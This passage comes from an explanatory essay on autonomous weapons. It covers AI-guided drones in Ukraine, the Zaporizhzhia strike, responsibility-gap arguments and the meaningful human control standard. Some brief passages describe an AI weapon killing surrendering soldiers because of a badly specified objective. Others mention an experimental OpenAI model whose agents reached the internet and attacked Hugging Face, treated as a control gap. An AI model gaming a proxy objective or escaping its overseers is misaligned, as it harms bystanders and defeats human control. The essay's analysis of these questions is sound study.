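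Use has also grown quickly. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-guided drones in 2024, when it built nearly two million drones in all. Bondar estimated that Ukraine wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, Breaking Defense reported. The developers of Russia's Tyuvik attack drone announced in May 2025 that mass production had started. They say it strikes by itself after an operator has set the target, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*.

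### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

In March 2025, Bondar found no fully autonomous systems on the battlefield. The best-documented case since then is a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Kramer (2026) reconstructed the attack for the New York Times in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*.

Russian operators sent about six small drones towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front. Ukrainian officials and drone experts believe one of them then chose its exact target, most likely the station's propane tanks. It instead hit the wall of a nearby apartment building and killed three people, including Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student.

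The drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. Investigators also found a Jetson Orin, a cheap minicomputer made by the American company Nvidia. Ukrainian officials said its contents were unencrypted and included pictures of the terrain for navigation and code that specified which kinds of object to attack. Times journalists photographed modules from two recovered drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were.

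This is good evidence that nobody was flying the drone. The evidence about how it chose its target is weaker, because outsiders have to trust one side in the war about what the code contained. The computer alone would prove little, because a drone can use such a computer just to find its way. Ukrainian intelligence has found the same brand of computer in an upgraded Shahed, a long-range attack drone, but United24 Media's *Russia deploys upgraded Shahed drones with Nvidia AI and Western tech* says only that it is "believed" to allow target recognition.

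People chose the petrol station, and this drone's software selected which part of it to hit. A homing missile may similarly select its point of impact on a ship that its operator chose. By that comparison, the drone was closer to a semi-autonomous weapon than the headlines suggested. But it probably counts as autonomous under the ICRC's definition, because its operators could not see which tanks it had found or whether those tanks were at the right station.

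The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the drone failed to get around a building. A drone flying to fixed coordinates might have hit the same wall, and nothing suggests that the software mistook people for propane tanks. Bondar called the strike the first documented case in which a Russian drone with autonomous targeting caused civilian deaths, a careful description because the drone had not selected the people it killed.

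A report that surfaced in June 2026 claims that Ukrainian forces went further around mid-2024, when drones they were testing near the town of Chasiv Yar killed Russian soldiers without human oversight after someone switched the drones to "Terminator mode". Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the claim as unconfirmed. Kramer reports that Ukraine has tested self-targeting systems, but that alone does not confirm the deaths.

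### The Army of Robots

Mykhailo Fedorov, whom President Zelensky dismissed as Ukraine's defence minister in July 2026, wants machines to replace infantry. On 26 September he launched the Army of Robots, a private initiative that will invest in companies, start its own projects and test robots with the military. Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, is the first lead investor in a related fund, according to Tech.eu's *Make robots fight instead of people* (2026).

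The Indian Express' *Sacked Ukranian defence minister launches ‘Army of Robots’ initiative* reports that Fedorov wants a humanoid robot to kill an enemy soldier within six months and robots to assault a position successfully without infantry within a year. It is less clear who would control the robots. NDTV's *In 'Avengers: Age Of Ultron' Moment, Ukraine Launches 'Army Of Robots'* (2026) quotes the initiative's website, which calls for "full autonomy", but a narrator in the launch video says people control the machines from a safe distance.

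Neither goal requires autonomy. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of remotely steered ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. Fedorov says his purpose is to save soldiers' lives, a strong reason in a country whose enemy has far more men, but remote control already keeps soldiers out of the trenches. The case for letting robots choose whom to shoot therefore has to rest on jamming and the shortage of pilots.

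### Limits set before launch

When nobody can intervene after launch, people have to control the drone beforehand. They can limit the types of target it may attack, and where and how long it may search. The company behind ZIR, for example, is working towards drones that find and destroy targets inside a set zone without communication.

Suppose a drone is to search for military trucks. The area is $A$ square kilometres and holds $\lambda$ civilian vehicles per square kilometre at the start. Another $r$ civilian vehicles enter each minute, and the search lasts $T$ minutes. If the software mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military truck with probability $q$, the expected number of such mistakes in a full search is

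$$F = q(\lambda A + rT)$$

Suppose $q$ is 5%. Four square kilometres of empty farmland might contain 0.4 civilian vehicles on average at the start of a ten-minute search, and 0.2 more might arrive during it, so $F$ is 0.03. In a town of the same size, with 800 civilian vehicles at the start and 200 arriving, $F$ is 50, and the drone will probably mistake a civilian car for a target before it finds a real one. If the operators cut the town search to one minute over a plot 100 metres square, with two vehicles there at the start and one arriving, $F$ falls to 0.15. The software would still accept a civilian vehicle as a target in about one search in seven.

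The limits on the farmland search look adequate only while the farmland stays empty. If 40 families flee across it in their cars, $F$ rises to about 2, although the operators have changed nothing. The operators may not learn of the convoy until afterwards, and even if they learn of it in time, they cannot call the drone back.

Even if the search is short, the operators' information can go out of date during the flight. At 25 metres a second, a drone needs more than nine minutes to cover the 14 kilometres from the front line to the Zaporizhzhia petrol station, and anyone could have driven in to fill up during that time.

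Limits on target type work best for things civilians do not use. Allowing attacks on tanks is much safer than allowing attacks on trucks, though Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed tanks, and the software can mistake decoys for real ones. A rule that allows attacks only on soldiers is far less useful. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that Ukrainian software could distinguish a tank from a person, but that developers had not worked out how to distinguish a soldier from a civilian, or a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one. Such a rule also would not protect a soldier who is surrendering.

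Limiting a drone's search area works only if the drone can locate itself accurately. If its position could be wrong by 300 metres in any direction, a search zone one kilometre square may become 1.6 kilometres square, more than two and a half times the area. In a Ukrainian test that the Kyiv Independent watched, light rain blurred the camera of a drone navigating by images and sent it off course for about 20 minutes. It then returned to its target, an empty car on a training field, but the same error over a town could have been dangerous.

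The Zaporizhzhia attack had narrow limits of this kind. The operators had sent the drone to a single petrol station, and its software was apparently looking for a particular type of object. Three people still died, because the limits covered what the drone would aim at but not what it might hit on the way. People who set such limits also have to consider everything along the approach, as they would for a shell that might fall short. They can avoid much of this danger by not sending the drone into a city. According to the Kyiv Independent, there is no chance that Ukraine will soon let its long-range drones choose their own targets, because they spend too long flying over Russian cities.

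Some experts think autonomous weapons could eventually be safer than shells and unguided bombs, which cannot check what they are about to hit. Designers could, for instance, program a drone to crash into open ground if it loses its target or detects something it cannot identify. This would help in some of the cases above, such as when a child walks up to the truck, if the software can recognise a child in time. But a drone programmed this way will also abandon many attacks on real targets, and a commander who has paid for it and is short of drones has a reason to make it abandon fewer.

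## Who is responsible when a learning weapon kills unlawfully

The operators who sent the drone to Zaporizhzhia could not stop it after launch, but they chose the petrol station as its target, so it is fairly clear that they and their superiors should answer for the attack. Responsibility is harder to assign if a weapon has learned to do something that nobody who built or launched it wanted. Some philosophers say such a weapon can leave a responsibility gap, where someone ought to answer for a harm but it would be unjust to hold any particular person responsible.

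*Killer Robots*, by the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), gives the best-known example. An autonomous aircraft bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. It has reasons for doing so, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too burdensome or that the bombing would frighten other enemy soldiers. It has not mistaken the soldiers for anything else, and nobody gave it confused orders. If a human pilot did this, prosecutors would charge him with a war crime.

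Sparrow argues as follows:

1. To fight a just war, an army must be able to hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible for choices that they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander is not responsible if the weapon really chooses its own targets.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish it.
5. There is no other candidate.
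6. It is therefore unethical to use such weapons in war.

He accepts that accidents sometimes leave nobody to blame, and objects only to weapons whose killings would typically leave nobody responsible. His argument concerns a far more autonomous weapon than any in use, one that learns from experience and forms its own beliefs and values. He thought the weapons of 2007 raised no more problems than other long-range weapons.

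The aircraft could commit the massacre without being conscious or cruel. In a note, Sparrow suggests that its "reasons" could result from a calculation that weighs factors such as friendly strength and enemy morale. A badly chosen proxy objective could therefore cause the massacre, for example if the designers rewarded the weapon for keeping friendly soldiers free to fight but forgot to penalise it for killing prisoners.

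### Learning and the loss of control

Matthias (2004) had made a similar argument about learning machines in general three years earlier, in *The responsibility gap*, though Sparrow does not cite him. Matthias's argument rests on the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, and control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely between alternatives.

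The manufacturer of an ordinary machine transfers control to the operator through the operating manual, which specifies what the machine will do. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. A man who burns his house down with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

Learning upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that records how each stretch of ground looks and how easy it was to cross, then uses these records to choose its route. One day it drives into a hole. The operator did not steer it there, and the programmer can say the method was sound and the vehicle relied on experience it had gathered on Mars. A machine that learns by trial and error while in use has to make some mistakes, so its designer has to permit them.

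Like Wiener, Matthias worried about time, because a designer may not hear of a fault until long afterwards, and some machines work too fast, or handle too many variables, for a person to supervise them as they run. But he thought society could not do without learning machines and would have to find new moral and legal rules for them. Sparrow, by contrast, concluded that armies should not use learning weapons.

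The argument is strongest for machines that keep learning during use. If engineers freeze a weapon's weights before an army fields it, the army can test the same version it will send into combat. Someone then has to decide that the tests were good enough, and that person can be held responsible for the decision.

### Designers and negligence

Sparrow gives two reasons for not holding the programmers responsible. They may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, and then the people who use it anyway take on the responsibility. And if the weapon learns, it may make choices that the programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He thinks blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

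He makes an exception for negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, and this exception may cover most real cases. Unlike parents, weapon makers design what they produce and sell it to air forces. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2016) compares a nearly competent weapon to a learner driver. It is negligent to let a learner drive alone, even if he can nearly drive.

Both sides also use the example of child soldiers. Sparrow thinks children act too independently for their commanders to control them, but understand too little to be responsible themselves. Simpson and Müller cite the Lord's Resistance Army in reply, which abducted and armed children in Uganda and neighbouring countries. They hold its leader, Joseph Kony, and his adult lieutenants responsible for the children's killings. They are surely right about Kony, but he wanted people killed, whereas nobody in Sparrow's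 example wanted the massacre.

A careful army is a better test. Suppose the designers trained the weapon to accept surrenders, tested it thoroughly and told the buyer about the small remaining risk, but it still kills someone who is surrendering. Nobody was negligent or reckless, meaning that nobody knowingly took an unjustified risk. If a well-trained human soldier murders prisoners against orders, people can at least blame the soldier, but here there seems to be nobody to blame.

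How often an army can honestly claim to be in this position depends on its testing. Suppose the weapon attacks surrendering soldiers once in 10,000 missions. A commander who uses it once can reasonably expect no massacre. But if the defence ministry plans 20,000 missions, the chance of at least one massacre is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{20{,}000} \approx 86\%$$

The ministry can foresee failures that no single commander could. Testers would need about 30,000 realistic trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than one in 10,000.

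Using an unpredictable weapon is not always reckless. The philosopher Seumas Miller argues that even self-learning weapons may be morally acceptable under some restricted conditions. A weapon that hunts submarines in an empty sea is unlikely to attack soldiers who are surrendering.

### What the commander controls

Sparrow accepts that a commander is responsible for a shell that lands off target, because the commander took that risk by ordering the gunners to fire. He thinks an autonomous weapon is different because, if it really selects its own targets, the orders it receives influence what it does but don't determine it. A court that punished the commander would therefore be punishing him for a decision he did not control.

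Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, replies that the commander controls the risk, even if he does not control the particular bombing. Himmelreich says a commander controls an outcome if he can give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if he gave the order and would not occur if he didn't.

Suppose an officer orders the weapon to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and it bombs a column. In some similar situations it would have bombed the same column, and in others it would have bombed something else or nothing. The officer therefore does not control whether it bombs that column, but he does control whether it might bomb anyone in the region, because he can leave it in the hangar.

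Himmelreich compares this to a killer who starts a machine that kills one of his two captives at random. The killer does not control which captive dies, but that does not excuse him. The killer has bad intentions, so Himmelreich adds the case of a mountain rescue commander who sends rangers to save an injured climber. The rescue fails, and the climber and a ranger die. The commander may have made the right decision, but she still has to explain why she took the risk, and perhaps apologise.

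The officer is answerable in the same way: he must explain his decision, whether or not he deserves blame for it. Himmelreich thinks this holds even if the weapon meant to kill people who had surrendered. The officer is answerable only if he had a real choice about using the weapon. If a general forced it on him, the general should presumably explain instead.

This is the best reply to Sparrow's argument, but it changes what the officer has to answer for. He can explain why he sent the weapon, but not why it bombed those men, and Sparrow thinks their relatives are entitled to know both who is responsible and why the men were killed. The killer also knew that a captive would die, whereas the officer knew only that something might go wrong. Himmelreich leaves open how improbable an outcome can be before controlling the risk is no longer enough to make someone responsible for it.

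An army could avoid the problem by requiring a person to approve every attack. Sparrow agreed that this would work for a while, but predicted that the speed of combat and weak radio links would push armies to drop the requirement. Jamming has since had much the effect he expected. He also noticed that the problem returns if the person approving the attack relies on software to tell friend from foe, as the Patriot crews did.

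### Why nobody can punish the machine

Sparrow argues that something can be held responsible only if it would make sense to punish it, and that punishment has to make the offender suffer. Docking a robot's wages, locking it up or destroying it would count as punishment only if people could feel sympathy for the robot, and would feel that they had seriously wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person, so sending it to die would be as serious as sending a human soldier, and the army would lose its reason for building it.

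Someone who rejects this theory of punishment can still accept the premise for current machines. When OpenAI shut down the experimental model that attacked Hugging Face, it prevented further damage, but few people would say that justice had been done to the model.

Arthur Samuel would have objected to an earlier step in Sparrow's argument. He held that any intentions a machine seems to have come from its programmer, so the machine makes no independent choice that could separate the programmer from the result. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* also rejects Sparrow's argument and argues that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle. But as Samuel's program showed, a programmer can be the source of a behaviour without foreseeing it, and people usually blame each other only for what they could have foreseen.

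### A tolerated level of risk

Simpson and Müller also deny that someone must be to blame for every wrongful death in war. They begin with the example of a bridge, whose tolerance level is how reliable it ought to be, given its cost, its usefulness and who bears the risk. If a seven-ton truck breaks a bridge marked for five tons, the driver is responsible. If the bridge collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is responsible. But if the bridge met a reasonable standard and a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, nobody is to blame, because the money for a stronger bridge was better spent elsewhere.

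Simpson and Müller would have public authorities set a tolerance level for each weapon, engineers build the weapon to meet it, and commanders stay within the weapon's limits. Anyone who fails to do their part is to blame for the deaths that result. If everyone does their part, the weapon may still kill some people wrongly, and nobody is to blame for those deaths. Simpson and Müller accept this gap in responsibility but do not think it makes the weapon impermissible.

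Simpson and Müller limit the risk that the authorities may accept from autonomous weapons. An army that includes them must pose a lower risk of unjust death to civilians on the other side than an all-human army would, and that risk must be as low as is technologically feasible. Suppose an all-human army would unjustly kill 40 of every 100,000 civilians, an army with robots would kill 30, and the same army with better sensors on its robots would kill 10. By this standard, it would be wrong to use the cheaper robots without the better sensors, even though they would kill fewer civilians than soldiers would, because the better sensors would reduce the risk further.

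Adding up deaths is not enough, because a policy may save lives overall by putting some people in greater danger. Simpson and Müller illustrate this with a population of 20 million, partly using examples from the philosopher James Lenman.

| Policy | Risk of death for each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Protect everyone equally | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
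| Endanger a minority | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Protect some more than others | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Endangering a minority leads to fewer deaths than protecting everyone equally, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die as before for the sake of everyone else. Under the last policy, nobody's risk rises. Simpson and Müller argue that autonomous weapons could work like this, sparing one side's soldiers the danger of combat and reducing the danger to the other side's civilians.

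This is convincing for malfunctions, but Sparrow's aircraft bombed the column deliberately. Simpson and Müller limit their argument about tolerance levels to weapons whose goals people have fixed, and rely on negligence for weapons that come close to choosing their own goals. The comparison of risks also has to cover the whole war. Simpson and Müller acknowledge that such weapons may make governments too ready to fight, so civilians could face more wars, even if each one is less dangerous. And the authority that sets the tolerance level will usually belong to the government that wants the weapon.

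### Accepting responsibility in advance

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war. They propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high enough standing agrees to take responsibility for what the machines do. For example, a defence minister might take responsibility for every autonomous weapon the army deploys.

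This removes much of the unfairness that worried Sparrow, since the minister volunteered, and it gives the relatives a named person to hold accountable. But accepting the consequences of a crime does not make someone guilty of it, just as a man who offers to serve a murderer's prison sentence does not become the murderer. The minister did not decide to bomb the prisoners, even if she promises to explain, compensate and resign. That promise might still make her ask harder questions before she signs.

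Signing could also become a mere formality. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) warns that leaders may use a machine's output as "moral insulation", so that violence feels technically authorised and they don't feel personally responsible for it. This is similar to Wiener's comparison with firing squads. The paper proposes requiring commanders to use their own judgement and answer for it, without banning military AI altogether.

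### From responsibility gaps to control gaps

Some philosophers, including Daniel Tigard, deny that there is a responsibility gap, a position that *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* calls deflationism. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue in *The risks of autonomous machines* that no blame is missing when an autonomous machine causes harm, because either nobody deserves blame or the blame belongs indirectly to people such as designers, manufacturers and regulators.

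Sparrow could answer that this only renames the problem, because he finds it intolerable that nobody should be to blame for a deliberate massacre. Himmelreich defines a responsibility gap as a case in which an agent that cannot be responsible does something, nobody else is responsible for it, and a person who had done the same thing would have been responsible. The massacre fits this definition, but Himmelreich notes that the actions of animals do too. When a wolf kills a hiker, nobody is to blame, and few people find that morally puzzling.

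Sparrow would naturally reply that nobody sent the wolf. But if it matters that somebody sent the weapon, the obvious place to look for responsibility is the decision to send it. That supports Himmelreich's view, although it doesn't fully explain to the relatives why the men died.

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp think the real problem is a control gap, which exists when a machine exposes people to more risk than is morally acceptable. Their later paper, *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks 2024), describes it as a mismatch between the causal control an agent exercises and the moral control it should have or imitate. Sparrow's aircraft has plenty of causal control, since it can find and destroy a column of soldiers, but it lacks whatever would stop it from doing so when they surrender.

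Veluwenkamp and Hindriks suggest four ways to close such gaps. Designers could try to make machines into moral agents, though that prospect looks remote, or use safety engineering, such as a built-in ban on attacking certain targets. The other two ways are social control and meaningful human control. Meaningful human control requires, among other things, that people can trace a weapon's actions back to someone who understood what it might do.

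The control gap is much closer to Wiener's concern than the responsibility gap is. In his example of a driver who hits a wall, it is clear who was driving. Wiener wanted to know whether people could understand a machine and stop it in time, whoever was to blame afterwards. A control gap exists before anyone gets hurt, so people can find and close it before then. OpenAI had one by late May, when its agents first got onto the internet. If it had stopped the runs then, nobody would have had to answer for an attack in July.

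Responsibility can also be clear when control is absent. A general who knowingly launches a weapon that nobody can predict or recall is clearly to blame for the harm it does, but blaming the general does not protect the people in its path.

Someone can still be responsible when there is a control gap. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks propose a "duty of moral control", and if that duty exists, somebody has it and is at fault for neglecting it. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) goes further, calling the existing concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposing to replace it with two concepts, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

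### Moral blame, war crimes and state responsibility

People can disagree about whether Sparrow's case leaves a gap because they mean different kinds of responsibility. Moral blame depends on what people knew, what they intended and how careful they were. A conviction for a war crime generally requires proof that a particular person acted with intent and knowledge, so carelessness is usually not enough. State responsibility requires only that the conduct is attributable to the state and breaches its legal obligations. The state must then make reparation, even if no court finds an individual guilty.

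The table applies all three to Sparrow's massacre, with different assumptions about what happened before it.

| What people did beforehand | Who deserves moral blame? | Who is guilty of a war crime? | Is the state responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commander knew that the weapon bombed surrendering soldiers and sent it where he expected a surrender | The commander | Probably the commander | Yes |
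| The designers never tested how it reacted to a surrender, and the commander did not know | The designers and the officials who approved it | Probably nobody | Yes |
| Everyone tested the weapon properly and used it within its limits | Perhaps nobody, though the commander must explain his decision | Nobody | Probably |

The legal doctrine of command responsibility offers limited help. It makes commanders liable if they knew or should have known that their forces were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. A machine without a guilty mind does not commit a crime in this sense, and the commander could not punish it. Himmelreich's argument about command is moral, so this legal difficulty does not refute it.

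Other doctrines might fill part of the gap. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* points out that the law has long dealt with people who direct others to do wrong, and discusses legal scholar Neha Jain's work on applying existing doctrines to autonomous weapons. If a man sends a small child to steal a purse, a court can treat the man as the thief. A similar rule would hold the commander responsible if he expected the massacre, but it would not cover designers who forgot to test for that possibility.

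State responsibility covers the most cases, but it may satisfy victims' relatives least. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranians who died on Flight 655, without admitting legal liability. The families got money, but no person accepted responsibility. Sparrow's first premise requires someone to do so, and a government payment does not obviously meet that requirement.

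In real cases, several people or organisations could usually be held responsible. After the Patriot shootdowns and the attack on Hugging Face, people argued about how to divide the blame among the many involved. Each may have done only a little wrong, so their combined wrongdoing can look much smaller than the harm.

### Dignity and the decision to kill

Even if the law made someone answerable for every death, many people would still object to a machine deciding to kill. Sparrow wrote in 2007 that if nobody can be responsible for killing our enemies, we treat them "like vermin". He drew on the American philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued in 1972 that what we intentionally do to a person must be "aimed at him as a subject". In *Robots and respect* (2016), Sparrow made respect central to his case against autonomous weapons, arguing that they fail to show respect for enemy soldiers or even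 express disrespect for them.

Surrender is a good example of what he may have in mind. A soldier who drops his rifle and raises his hands is asking another person to spare him. A pilot may refuse, but she can understand the request. A weapon compares the soldier's outline with a target profile, so even if it correctly spares him, nobody has considered whether he should live.

A reply with almost the same title, *Robots and Respect* (2016), argues that accepted weapons are no different in this way. A gunner who shells a wood 15 kilometres away doesn't consider the individual men in it either. Simpson and Müller add that what counts as disrespect depends partly on convention. They expect people to get used to robots that kill, much as shoppers got used to self-checkout terminals. They concede that, for now, many people may find being hunted by a robot so horrifying that they would prefer a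 greater risk of being killed by a human.

The argument from convention is weak, because people can get used to things that are wrong. The comparison with artillery is more troublesome for Sparrow. He can accept part of it, since in 2007 he had already criticised anti-personnel mines because nobody takes responsibility for deciding whom they kill. People who want to be consistent might therefore reject some existing weapons instead of accepting new ones. But if he wants to allow artillery, he has to say that choosing to shell a particular wood at a particular time is a decision about the men in it. Sending an autonomous weapon to the same wood for ten minutes might then count as such a decision too.

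The roboticist Ronald Arkin takes the opposite view. According to Simpson and Müller, he thinks armies may use autonomous weapons so long as fewer people die than if human soldiers fought. He has argued that robots might obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they don't need to fire first to protect themselves and don't act out of fear or anger. Revenge, one of the motives in Sparrow's example, is much more common in soldiers than in machines. A machine might also have avoided the mistake of the Vincennes crew, who seem to have misread their instruments because they expected an attack.

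If Arkin is right, protecting dignity by banning robots with good sensors would mean more civilian deaths. Using the earlier figures, an army that banned them would unjustly kill 40 of every 100,000 civilians instead of 10. That would be hard to justify to the 30 additional victims by saying that at least a person had decided to kill them.

But his claim is far from established. Simpson and Müller call the likely effect on civilians a deep and difficult question, and cite the computer scientist Noel Sharkey, who thinks the risk would rise. A weapon that feels no anger can still bomb prisoners if doing so raises its score. A fault in a weapon's software may also be present in every copy, whereas a soldier who commits murder is one person. Soldiers sometimes refuse criminal orders, but a weapon will do so only if its designers have made it able to recognise them.

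Some of the benefits Arkin describes come from distance rather than autonomy. The operator of a remote-controlled robot doesn't need to shoot first to protect himself either.

An army might get much of the benefit by giving software a veto. A person would have to approve each attack, and the weapon would not fire if its software detected a surrender. Suppose the person wrongly approves 2% of attacks on surrendering soldiers and the software misses 5% of surrenders. If their errors were independent, only $0.02 \times 0.05 = 0.1\%$ of such attacks would go ahead. In practice, smoke or darkness could cause both to err, so the real figure would be higher. The arrangement also needs a working communications link and enough time for the person to look, which armies often lack in the situations where they most want autonomy.

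## Meaningful human control as a standard

Meaningful human control is a proposed standard for weapons under which people, not machines, must govern the use of force in substance as well as in form. An officer who approves a strike without any basis for judging it has control only in form.

### How the phrase spread

According to Liu and Xu's *Human-controllable AI* (2025), the British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapons. By 2014, the concept was a central theme of UN talks on autonomous weapons. In 2015, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and about 1,000 AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control".

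*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) quotes Kerstin Vignard of the UN's disarmament research institute, who gave some reasons in 2014 for the phrase's appeal. She thought "control" was more precise than talk of loops and less passive than "judgment". In her view, "meaningful" drew attention to the quality of the control, and the whole phrase implied that people answer for each attack.

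The vagueness of "meaningful human control" probably helped at least as much, since nobody wants to oppose it. A campaigner can take the phrase to mean that a person must approve every attack, a general that attacks must be carefully planned, and a manufacturer that the weapon must have an abort button. All three can support the same sentence and put off their disagreement until someone asks about a particular weapon. Liu and Xu report that supporters and critics of autonomous technology both use the phrase without an agreed definition, and that it is not part of existing international humanitarian law. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UN's expert group now uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but this wording is hardly more definite.

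### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, wanted a definition of meaningful human control that engineers could design for. They began with the free will debate, in which philosophers have long asked what kind of control makes a person responsible for an action. John Fischer and Mark Ravizza had answered that the process leading to the action must respond to reasons and must be the person's own. An agoraphobic who sees someone in danger in the street may know he should help but be unable to leave the house, so his decision does not respond to the reason he recognises. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but those reasons are somebody else's.

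Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply these ideas to a whole system of people, machines and procedures. Their first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts in its environment.

They take the idea of tracking from the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. Suppose a man watching a Wimbledon final goes to make coffee, comes back to see Federer serving for the match, and switches off, sure that Federer has won. In fact rain has stopped play, and the broadcaster is showing the previous year's final. Play later resumes and Federer does win. The man's belief is true and he has good grounds for it, but he does not know the result, because he would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost.

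Similarly, a weapon's sensors track whether children are near a target only if they would detect children who were there and would not report any who weren't. Good results don't prove this, because a program can get them by relying on the background. The tank program relied on bare earth, and another program used snow to tell wolves from huskies.

Tracking requires the system to detect the children and to call off the attack if their presence would give the commander a decisive reason not to attack. A system can also track the reasons of its designers or of the legislators who regulate it.

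The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may justly hold them responsible for those effects.

The name comes from cases like drunk driving. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but he is still responsible because the crash traces back to his earlier decision to drink when he knew he would drive. Van den Hoven had argued that pilots have a similar duty to check beforehand, or have others check, that an aircraft's systems will let them do what they ought to do in an emergency. Designers have a duty to make such checks possible.

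It matters that one person has both kinds of understanding. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but think the army is responsible for its use, while the officers accept responsibility for using it but overestimate what it can do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say this leaves a responsibility gap. Something similar may have happened before the Minab strike, when Palantir and some military staff each seem to have left it to the other to find flaws in the intelligence.

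### Why nobody has to press a button

Some critics of autonomous weapons, including the philosopher Peter Asaro, insist that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue instead that a person can control an outcome from far away or long beforehand, provided the system responds to the right reasons and someone understands it well enough to answer for it.

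A human operator with a button may add no meaningful control. One example, from Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, is an operator "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". The reported 20-second checks of the names Lavender produced are a real case, since checking that a target was a man did not make the system's targeting depend on whether he was a fighter.

A veto button can still be the best way to satisfy the tracking condition. If a weapon cannot recognise a surrender but an operator watching its video can, her veto makes the whole system respond to surrenders. She is needed because she can see the surrender and stop the attack, so the arrangement fails if jamming cuts off her video.

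### One weapon over the sea and over a town

A hypothetical loitering weapon searches for military radars. It recognises a radar by its signal, dives into it and explodes. It has no camera, and nobody can recall it.

An officer first sends the weapon to search a stretch of open sea for 30 minutes. Reconnaissance shows only enemy warships in the area and no civilian vessel within 19 kilometres of its edge. A merchant ship travelling at 20 knots (37 kilometres an hour) covers 18.5 kilometres in that time, so no such ship can reach the area before the search ends. The officer knows that the weapon cannot detect civilians and that people will rightly blame her if it kills any.

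This use meets both conditions. Her reasons are to destroy enemy radars and spare civilians, and attacking whatever emits a military radar signal serves both in this place and for this length of time. The tracing condition is met because she understands the weapon and her own responsibility.

She then sends the same weapon over a town for six hours to find a radar mounted on a truck. The crew may have parked the truck beside a hospital. If they have, she has a strong reason not to attack, but the weapon will detect the same signal and dive as it would in an empty field. Tracking therefore fails, although tracing still holds because she knows the truck may be beside a hospital and that the weapon would attack it anyway.

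Checking the hospital car park just before launch would not help much, because the search lasts six hours and the truck could drive there in a few minutes. Even at sea, a six-hour search would need a 222-kilometre margin to keep out the same merchant ship.

The weapon passes in one case and fails in the other because the conditions apply to the weapon together with its users, its surroundings and the time it is active. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly argue that a self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful human control if it has a lane that cyclists cannot enter. A government applying this standard would have to say where and for how long an army may use each weapon it approves.

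The verdict on the sea search is somewhat generous. The weapon would also dive into a warship that had surrendered with its radar on. The search passes only if such a surrender is unlikely enough within half an hour that the system still responds adequately to the relevant reasons, and the theory gives no numerical threshold for adequacy.

A harder problem appears when the officer's attitude changes. The table gives three versions of the search over the town.

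| What the officer knows and wants | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| She knows the weapon cannot recognise a hospital, wants to spare the patients and takes the risk | Fails | Passes |
| She believes the weapon avoids hospitals, and the designers know it doesn't but feel no responsibility for its use | Fails | Fails |
| She knows the weapon cannot recognise a hospital and doesn't care about the patients | Passes, if only her reasons count | Passes |

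The callous officer seems to have more control than the one who wants to spare the patients. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept such results. In their example, a commander deliberately uses a weapon that cannot obey the laws of war, and they say both conditions hold because the weapon does what she wants. They regard control as necessary but not sufficient for a good outcome. The callous officer is still guilty of an unlawful attack.

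That is a reasonable way to assign blame, but it makes the standard a weak protection for the patients. A regulator could avoid this by ruling that the relevant reasons are those in the law of armed conflict, whatever the officer wants. All three versions would then fail. The theory allows this ruling but does not require it, so a treaty that adopted the standard would need to specify whose reasons count.

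### Turning the theory into design requirements

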